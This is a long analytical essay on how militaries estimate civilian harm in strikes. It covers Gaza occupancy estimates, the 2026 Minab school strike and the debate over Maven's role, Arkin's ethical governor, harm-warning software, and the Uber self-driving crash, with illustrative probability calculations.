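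Old population figures can add to the undercount. Just Security points out that over a quarter of Gaza's population was born after a ten-year-old census was taken, so a house of twelve people might appear in the records as nine. This would happen only if the lists for individual buildings were as old as the figures for the blocks, and the leaked data does not show that they were.

Some errors may raise the estimate instead. Cell towers locate phones imprecisely, so the software may assign a phone to the wrong side of a sector boundary. Displaced people who bring phones into a sector also make it look fuller. These errors would not cancel out the effect of a power cut, which takes many phones off the network at once.

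### Could the military have checked each building?

A Just Security article uses the term "statistical proportionality" for applying the proportionality rule with such estimates. Its main legal objection is that the IDF did not take feasible precautions. Gaza is about 25 miles long, and drones and border cameras watch it constantly. According to the article, the IDF can observe any building there within minutes or even seconds, so it cannot justify a general practice of not looking by claiming that looking is infeasible.

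Israel's legal history supports the objection. In 2002, an Israeli strike on the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh also killed 14 bystanders. A government commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put proper resources into examining the expected civilian harm.

The IDF has not explicitly defended the statistical method in legal terms. According to an article in Just Security, it would probably argue that better intelligence may not have been feasible in the first days of the war, that a rough figure is better than none, and that Hamas made precautions harder by operating among civilians. The article accepts that these arguments may hold in some cases, perhaps many, but not that they give the IDF blanket permission to skip the checks.

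Whether the military could feasibly have checked who was home depends partly on the pace of the bombing. A drone can look at any one building within a minute, but it cannot watch hundreds of them through the night. New Lines Magazine examined an Israeli strike in Beirut that killed one man in a single room and spared his family. An analyst it consulted thought the operation had probably combined phone location with human sources. The strike shows what the military can do for one target, though the analyst also called the survival of the man's wife and child "pure luck". According to +972's sources, many of the people Lavender marked were junior militants who posed no immediate threat. If so, the military could have attacked fewer of them and checked each house more carefully.

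Whether a rough figure is better than none also depends on what planners would have used otherwise. Without phone data, they would still have had the list of prewar residents and would have counted ten people in the house of ten. The phone data gave them a reason to lower that number. Some reduction is reasonable, since treating every evacuated house as full would rule out strikes that would harm nobody. But the reduction needs evidence about the house itself, and a rate for the whole sector is weak evidence once the target is known to be inside.

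Just Security compares the method with the way Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production during the Second World War. They estimated 246 tanks a month, while intelligence reports had put it at 1,400 and German records later showed 245. Their estimate was a national total. The IDF's map may be similarly useful for estimating how many people remain in northern Gaza, but an attacker has to know how many are in one building.

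### When a better estimate would have changed the decision

Checking who is at home is useful only if some result would stop the strike. According to Abraham's sources, the military at first allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reported a similar finding by the *New York Times*, that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to JTA, the army told the *Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement but that its methods "adhere to the rules of law".

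With a limit of 20, a house with ten relatives inside would pass whether the estimate was two, five or ten. The estimate would matter only if several families were sheltering there. One officer said that the limit later fell to five for a time, which made attacks difficult "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The estimate could then change the outcome, because a family of ten in a half-emptied sector would count as five and pass, although the strike would kill ten people, twice the limit.

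Some critics therefore see the estimate more as a justification for the deaths than as a cause of them. Several of +972's sources attributed the mass killing of civilians to lenient policy, not to mistakes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The estimate could have been a cause at some times and a justification at others, because it mattered more when the limit was lower.

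### Correcting the model with counts after strikes

Counts after strikes could have shown whether the formula worked. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to bereaved relatives' phone calls to learn whom a strike had killed. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this check for junior targets to save time. +972 Magazine reported that the number of civilians killed at one school in 2025 was three times the army's estimate of how many people were there. American and Israeli officials had warned senior commanders that the method was inaccurate, according to media reports cited by Just Security. Just Security proposes feeding counts after each strike back into the formula, broken down by weapon, building type and other circumstances. No treaty clearly requires such reviews, though many states regard them as good practice.

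The breakdown would need to include why the military chose each building. Suppose the formula predicts two people in each of 200 houses. The military strikes 100 of them after an alert, and each of those actually has eight people inside. It strikes the other 100 because weapons are stored there, and each of those has two. Reviewers who pooled all the strikes would find an average of five people per house and raise every estimate to five. That estimate would still be three too low for the houses with alerts and would now be three too high for the others.

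Just Security also proposes combining the statistics with surveillance before a strike. In a green sector, the formula gives a 0.2 chance that a family stayed. If a drone with a miss rate of 0.3 then detects nobody, Bayes' rule lowers the expected number of relatives in a house of ten to 0.7. But if the target has just come home, and one in five men from departed families is at home anyway, the chance that his family stayed starts at 0.56. The same drone result then leaves an expected 2.7 relatives in the house, nearly four times as many.

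The military could also test the formula without bombing anything, by picking houses at random in a green sector, watching them for a day or two, and comparing the estimate with the number of people who come and go. Doing the same for houses where a target had just returned would show how far the sector's rate understates the number of people inside.

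## The Minab school strike of February 2026

According to Airwars (2026), at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US planners apparently had no estimate of how many civilians were inside the school, because their records listed the building as part of a military base. The formula reported from Gaza did produce estimates, though they were too low for many houses.

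The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its findings. Outsiders know about the causes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters and from satellite images.

### How many people died

The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that people were entering and leaving the school when the missiles hit. After news of bombing in Tehran, staff had phoned parents to collect their children. One father left with his son about ten minutes before the explosions, but some other parents died at the school. Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, which made the deaths hard to count.

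Several of the competing figures come from Iranian officials. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count, and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) quotes a higher one from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media. A letter from UN human rights experts, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), also gives a total.

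| Who counted | Deaths | Details | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors | At least 108 | Estimate at the end of the first day, probably too low | Associated Press |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child | Crust News |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults | Associated Press |
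| Iranian state media | 168 | Total | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| UN human rights experts | At least 168 | Letter of July 2026 | OHCHR |
| Iran's UN ambassador | At least 175 | Statement reported in March | The Independent |

The minimum of 157 has the best support, because Airwars matched it to named people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) uses the same minimum. The figure of 182 may come from someone mistaking a total of 168 for the number of children. The UN experts' letter describes almost all the dead as women and girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils.

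### What the records contained

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the Associated Press, Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the strike. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families, but all were civilians.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. In commercial satellite images, walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

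At least one US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database for targeting, so the remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst, apparently the same person, had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, and that the people who developed the targets did not know it was one. Nobody has disclosed the age of the imagery the planners used, but if it showed no wall between the school and the base, it was probably older than the analyst's discovery.

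The database entry came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces. The New York Times (2026) reported that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which may help explain why the entry for a naval site went uncorrected for so long.

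The databases also contained general warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed them, Cohen reports. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again. A commander could have acted on these warnings without seeing the analyst's note.

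### How a record loses reliability with age

Suppose that 3% of the sites in a database change use each year (an illustrative rate). After one year, 97% of the entries are still right. After two years, 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, are right. The share of sites that have changed t years after the last verification is:

1 − 0.97^t

| Years since last verification (illustrative) | Share of sites that have changed | Changed sites in a list of 1,000 |
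|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30 |
| 3 | 9% | 87 |
| 7 | 19% | 192 |
| 10 | 26% | 263 |

Only some changes turn a military site into a civilian one. If one change in five does, about 4% of the seven-year-old entries are now civilian sites, or 38 in a list of 1,000. The formula also assumes that all sites are equally likely to change and that none changes back. But an office building on the edge of a base is probably much more likely than a missile silo to become a school.

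A planner cannot see this loss of reliability if entries lack a date of last verification. Suppose that analysts verified half of 1,000 entries a year ago and the other half ten years ago. About 15 of the recently verified entries and 131 of the others are now wrong. Without the dates, a planner knows only that each entry has a 15% chance of being wrong. A planner with time to check 500 sites would find about 73 of the wrong entries by choosing at random, but could find all 131 in the older half by using the dates.

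The date has to show when someone last compared the entry with the site. The date of the last edit can mislead, because an analyst may have corrected the spelling of a place name last month without looking at the building.

People can see the date on an entry and still not act on it. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders knew that many entries were old and approved the strikes anyway. A database could instead make waiting the default by blocking entries past a certain age from use in a strike until an analyst had verified them again.

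### Why the civilian estimate left out the pupils

A collateral damage estimate normally leaves out the people inside a purely military target. Because the records listed the school as a Guard building, its pupils did not count as bystanders.

Mistaking a school for part of a military base is a different error from miscounting the people in a building. An analyst who counts five residents instead of ten still has a reason to look for a smaller weapon or a safer hour. When an analyst mistakes a civilian building for a military one, the civilians inside are left out of the calculation altogether, so the usual ways of reducing harm no longer help them. A smaller warhead may spare the neighbours but still destroy the school. A planner who knew about the school could have attacked the base at night, but one who thought the whole compound was military had no reason to avoid school hours for the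 pupils' sake.

Suppose a strike would kill two civilians in nearby houses, and the target holds 150 civilians if its record is wrong. With a 4% chance that the record is wrong, the people inside add 0.04 × 150, or 6, to the expected deaths, for a total of 8. A planner who treats the record as certain expects 2.

| Planner's response (illustrative) | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Strike as planned | 8 |
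| Halve the harm to neighbours with a smaller weapon | 7 |
| Establish the building's use first, and cancel if it is civilian | 1.9 |

The doubt rule is meant to protect buildings such as schools when their use is uncertain, but it only helps if someone has a doubt. An entry that lists a building's status without a probability or a date gives the reader little reason to doubt it.

A second check is the Pentagon's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating it. If a school doesn't appear on an outdated list, that is only weak evidence that no school is there. If analysts compiled both the target list and the no-strike list before the school opened, comparing them would not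 reveal the school.

### The dispute over AI's part

The main software behind the campaign was the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and displays it on a digital map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command used the system by March 2026.

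*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces identify priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. By this account, people had mislabelled the site as a Guard facility years earlier, and the data still described it that way.

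Reports differ on whether a language model helped with the selection. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role. Neither account shows that Claude caused the error in the school's record, which was older than the model.

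Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' view in its headline. The Washington Post (2026) similarly reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. They said some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

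Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because people can make the mistake of relying too much on software even when it works as designed. If Maven did not check for stale records, the lack of a warning about Minab was not evidence that the record was current.

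The formula for the blank camera image shows how much this misunderstanding could matter for a seven-year-old entry with a 19% chance that the site has changed. Software that never looks for stale records has a miss rate of 1, so the lack of a flag leaves the chance at 19%. A user who believes the software catches nine out of ten changed sites would lower their estimate to 2.3%, and might reasonably decide that another check was not worth the time.

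Palantir's reply concerns who is responsible for the data. It doesn't settle whether the company or the Pentagon had made clear to users what Maven didn't check. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. Users would also need to know how many anomalies the features miss before treating an unflagged target as safer.

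Accuracy figures for Maven from 2024 are out of date. Even a current score for recognising objects in images would be little help in assessing the risk of this kind of failure, because software can recognise a building correctly and still take its use from an old record. Evidence about Maven's effect on civilians is also limited. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed its early use in Somalia and found that harm increased, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, since the number of strikes or the choice of targets could also affect the toll.

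### Speed and the time to check

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack had left less time for further confirmation. Semafor reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

According to Woodcock and Dorsey, AI-enabled targeting puts a structural strain on the law. An example with invented figures shows one way speed could create such a strain. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to prepare a target by hand and half an hour to verify it with fresh imagery. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes, but verification still takes half an hour.

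| Targets a team can prepare in 500 working hours (illustrative) | Without verification | With verification | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 125 | 111 | 11% |
| With software | 6,000 | 857 | 86% |

Verification takes as long as before, but skipping it now yields thousands of extra targets instead of 14, so commanders under pressure to produce a long list have a much stronger incentive to skip it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials said the software largely did what its designers intended, but the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

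However, speed on the first day is a weak explanation for the failure at Minab. The school could not move and its record had been wrong for about a decade, so it could have been checked before the war began. At half an hour per check, as in the example, 50 analysts could verify 1,000 sites in ten hours. If ten of those sites held 50 civilians each and the analysts found eight of them, the checks would save 400 lives.

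According to Semafor, people reviewing the target from old records would probably not have questioned its military status unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. The playground markings might have led them to doubt it even from a single recent image. A specialist in civilian harm might also have searched for nearby schools. But Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

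In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes in Iran, including the one on the school (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that failing to keep the targeting data current was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible, according to Crust News.

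The mission also accused the United States of acting recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and a court would have to decide what the commanders knew. The reported warnings suggest they knew many records were unreliable, but not that they knew this building was a school.

Whether that counts as awareness of a substantial risk may depend on whether one considers each target separately or the whole list. In the example of seven-year-old records, any one entry has only about a 4% chance of being a civilian site. But a commander who approves 1,000 such entries without checking them is almost certain to hit at least one civilian site and should expect to hit about 38. A commander who treats each record as correct because it probably is would overlook this combined risk.

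### The unpublished investigation

An initial US military inquiry had found by early March that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump publicly blamed Iran that month. In June he said that "mistakes are made", but Airwars noted that the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the Guard base.

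An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings from a fuller investigation in April. In July, a US official told Cohen that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect its release until after the elections of 3 November. According to Crust News, which summarises Bloomberg's account, the report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

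By early July, the military had also not carried out the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Analysts had completed the first two stages, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, within a week. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed.

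Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers access to what investigators had learned from interviews. Cohen's sources said this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes.

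## Software built to weigh or flag civilian harm

The Maven software helped US forces find targets in Iran quickly, but it apparently did not check whether the records behind those targets were current. Some researchers have instead designed software to block or question attacks that may harm civilians. The first detailed design was the "ethical governor" for armed robots, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding.

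### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor can allow the attack, block it, or change the weapon or the aim. It cannot start an attack.

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys, come from the orders for a particular mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add that an operator must read and tick off every obligation before the mission, and so accept responsibility for it. Only a human may override a prohibition.

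If the attack passes this test, the governor searches for the least harmful way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", which combines casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high relative to the target's importance, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

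A table defines "too high" by matching five levels of military necessity to four levels of collateral damage. A target at level 1, the lowest, justifies no collateral damage, level 2 justifies low damage, and levels 3 and 4 justify medium damage. Level 5 justifies even high damage, although the proportionality rule has no such exemption for very valuable targets. The designers made up these values for the demonstration.

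Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

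### What the governor takes as given

In both scenarios, the governor started with a correct list of who was present and what they were, so it did not have to work out whether the people at the funeral were soldiers or whether anyone lived in the apartment building. The designers acknowledged that they were assuming targets would be identified accurately, and argued that this would eventually be possible.

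The design does allow for doubt about the target. The robot's perception software gives each possible target a category, such as "combatant", and a level of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can manoeuvre to get more evidence. Above the threshold, the governor treats the identification as true. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the software is 92% certain that a convoy carrying 20 people is military (illustrative figures). If a wrong identification would mean that all 20 are civilians, an attack that kills everyone in the convoy adds 1.6 expected civilian deaths (8% of 20), which the carnage estimate leaves out.

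The threshold doesn't protect people the sensors have missed, because the software assigns a certainty only to what it detects. The governor blocks an attack if it lacks evidence that the target is an enemy, but if it lacks evidence of a nearby hospital or family, no prohibition applies, the carnage estimate is too low, and the attack may go ahead. The search for the lowest carnage makes this worse through the selection effect, because it favors positions that look harmless, including those where the sensors missed people nearby.

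### Arkin's answer to doubt, and his critics

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they do not need to protect themselves. A robot can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even at the risk of being destroyed. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine more sources of information. He thinks they can avoid "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias that affects people under stress. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and cites a US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants.

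Accepting risk to the machine would not have resolved the doubt in Kabul, because the drones' operators were already far from danger and fired to protect people at the airport. A robot would have faced the same choice between waiting and protecting others. It would also have fallen into scenario fulfillment if its input had described water containers as explosives.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from systems nobody has yet developed. He distinguishes the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm from the hard one of deciding whether to attack at all. In his example, software might reduce the deaths at a school from 200 children to 50 by selecting a different bomb, but this does not show that killing 50 is acceptable. The governor's search addresses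 the easy problem, but for the hard one it relies on a table of made-up values. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, also describes distinguishing civilians and judging proportionality as fundamentally difficult to turn into constraints.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that to judge proportionality, a robot must not only recognise a rifle but also find and count unarmed people, including children, from a moving camera in cluttered surroundings. He also doubts that a robot could refer every uncertain case to a human, because if we can't trust its ethical judgements, we can't trust it to identify the unreliable ones.

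This last argument works better for ethical judgement than for perception. A detector that makes many mistakes can still be well calibrated, and testers can check whether it is. But the result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so a confidence threshold chosen with a public test set could fail in a new place, as the detector did in the Japan search.

Sparrow concedes that the problem is easier in settings with few civilians, such as anti-submarine warfare. But he rejects Arkin's view that robots should be judged by comparison with human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters is not excused because other soldiers usually kill three. Arkin could reply that a civilian who survives because of the switch to robots has good reason to want it. They disagree partly about whether only the total number of deaths matters, so better sensors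 alone would not settle the argument.

The US military does not seem to have told Arkin whether it would use the governor. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". In a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin called the governor a prototype and said that ethical battlefield software was probably "a decade or two away".

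### Later models and their thresholds

Some later researchers have tried to prove that a machine will follow its ethical rules. Arkin's UNODA paper describes British work that verifies whether an unmanned aircraft's software picks the most ethical plan available. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, the method begins with a mathematical model of the aircraft and its environment. The proof applies only to that model, so it gives no assurance about anyone the model leaves out.

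*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) covers attacks on an enemy's AI systems, which may share computers or data with civilian services. Its model records how far the effects could spread (from one data centre to networks in several countries), how long they would last, and how severe and how likely the harm would be. One rule flags a risk of collateral damage if the target system's data quality scores 0.5 or less. Another calls for steps to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe".

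Maathuis and Cools demonstrate their model on an invented cyberattack against a military system that shares infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. The enemy has labelled its civilian and military data badly, so data quality scores 0.45. The harm is severe and has a probability of 0.81. Both rules apply, and the model recommends a measure such as delaying the attack until the civilian systems can be disconnected. The example shows that the rules work as written, but Maathuis and Cools do not compare the model's forecasts with the results of any real attack.

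The second rule uses probability only as a cutoff. Suppose one attack has a 0.7 chance of cutting off care for 1,000 patients, another has a 0.8 chance of cutting off care for ten, and both outcomes count as severe. The rule calls for precautions only in the second case, although the expected number of patients affected is 700 in the first and eight in the second. Schmitt and Schauss write that discussions of targeting law commonly treat certainty as a fixed threshold. Their formula multiplies harm by its probability, which would avoid this result.

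The second rule also does not apply if nobody enters a probability, so a severe harm of unknown likelihood triggers no precautions. The first rule is more cautious because it treats poor data as a warning. However, it measures how well the enemy has organised its data, not how confident the attacker should be in the forecast.

### Using detection only to warn

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the research organisation CNA, proposes a more limited role for software. It would warn the people in charge that something may be wrong, rather than decide whether an attack is proportionate. One alert would tell them that someone had entered the target area. The software would also compare the images used for the collateral damage estimate with newer ones and alert them to differences, such as extra cars outside a building.

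The proposals draw on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. A leading cause in recent US operations was people entering the target area unnoticed. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes anyone entering the area harder to see. In Afghanistan, some crews learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. Software could monitor that wider view continuously.

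In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, troops had instead mistaken civilians for the target, which an alert about newcomers does not correct. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore also propose alerts for when a crew has started following the wrong vehicle and when a protective symbol, such as a red cross, is visible. Australian forces have tested symbol recognition in field experiments.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that an alert and an automatic pause could have given decision-makers in Kabul more time. An alert about the child who was visible two minutes before launch might have done so, but one about Ahmadi's cousin would not have helped, because the strike cell already believed the cousin was an accomplice. A database of civilian sites, which they also recommend, might have helped more by showing that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid group's office.

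At Minab, an alert based on comparing old and new images might have revealed the school. In Gaza, a family already asleep indoors would have set off neither alert, because nobody would have entered the area and the building would have looked the same.

### Why silence is not clearance

A warning tool has an advantage over software that approves attacks. A false alarm causes a delay, and if the tool misses a civilian, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided that they do not treat the lack of a warning as proof that nobody is there.

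An example with invented figures shows how much that condition matters. Civilians walk into the target area shortly before 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. Without the tool, the crews notice them half the time and hold fire, so 25 strikes harm civilians. The tool's errors are independent of the crews', and every correct alert stops a strike.

| Tool's miss rate (illustrative) | Strikes that harm civilians: no tool | With the tool, crews keep looking | With the tool, crews stop looking |
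|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 30 |

If crews stop looking for people themselves, the tool does more harm than good whenever it misses more people than they did. The absence of an alert is still some evidence that nobody is there. With a miss rate of 40% and false alarms in 10% of the strikes where nobody enters, it lowers the chance that someone is present from 5% to 2.3%. A crew that treats 2.3% as zero makes the same mistake as the flood controller who assumed a district was empty because its image was blank.

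The tool in this example also raises 95 false alarms alongside its 30 correct alerts, so crews may learn to ignore it. If crews keep checking its alerts, the tool prevents 15 harmful strikes. At two deaths per strike, that saves 30 lives, which outweighs the harm from false alarms unless each one leads to about a third of a death on average. A delay is unlikely to do that much harm when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but it might when troops are under fire.

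Similar tools are already on the market. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a target. The software always checks the no-strike list, and users choose its other data sources. A related tool uses AI to detect civilians who move into the area, and the user can confirm or reject each detection. The magazine suggests that such checks could speed up approvals by assuring commanders that the risk to civilians is low.

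That use treats an empty search result as clearance. A search can come back empty because the area has no schools, but also because the list is out of date or the user chose too small a radius. The software should distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "could not search", and show each source's age and measured miss rate. Otherwise, a tool meant to identify schools like the one in Minab could make planners more confident that no school is there.

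### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joins Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states meet several conditions, including meaningful human control, reliable data, and systems whose outputs people can predict, explain and trace. The briefing also covers AI that assesses expected civilian harm but leaves out fully autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

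Human Rights Watch argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. It also argues that attackers who use AI to speed up their own decisions cannot cite a lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. These concerns also apply to warning tools. Lewis and Ilachinski propose alerts but do not establish how many civilians the alerts would miss, and an alert is useless if nobody has time to look at it before moving to the next target.

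It is less clear whether the moratorium would ban such alerts. If people choose a target without AI and then stop because of an alert, AI was not the basis for an attack. If they go ahead because the software found nobody, the attack was arguably based on AI. A moratorium could let people use the software's output as a reason to delay or cancel a strike, but never as a reason to carry one out.

Banning the alerts would also have a drawback, because strikes would continue without them and planners would still rely on uncalibrated collateral damage estimates. Human Rights Watch is right that a probability cannot replace a legal judgement, but ignoring probabilities does not make a commander any more certain about who is in the building. Its case is much stronger against software that produces targets, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, because an error in that software can start an attack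 on a civilian.

Militaries could measure an alert's miss rate outside combat by running the software on recorded video from past strikes, including strikes that harmed nobody, and comparing its warnings with what investigators later found. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, so a low miss rate in Afghan villages would not justify trusting the same software over a city.

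## Self-driving cars that misread a person on the road

A drone crew alerted to a civilian can still hold its fire, but a self-driving car has to detect people, predict where they will go and choose a manoeuvre by itself, often within a second or two. Detailed records of two crashes show how uncertainty about a person can be lost between detection and braking.

### A label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental driving software with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded.

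| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
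| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Each time the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions, and it could not calculate a speed from the one position it had left. Without a speed, it could not account for the movement of a pedestrian, who at 1.4 metres per second crosses more than five metres of road in four seconds. It therefore tracked Herzberg until the crash without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

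The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had sometimes seen people cross mid-block.

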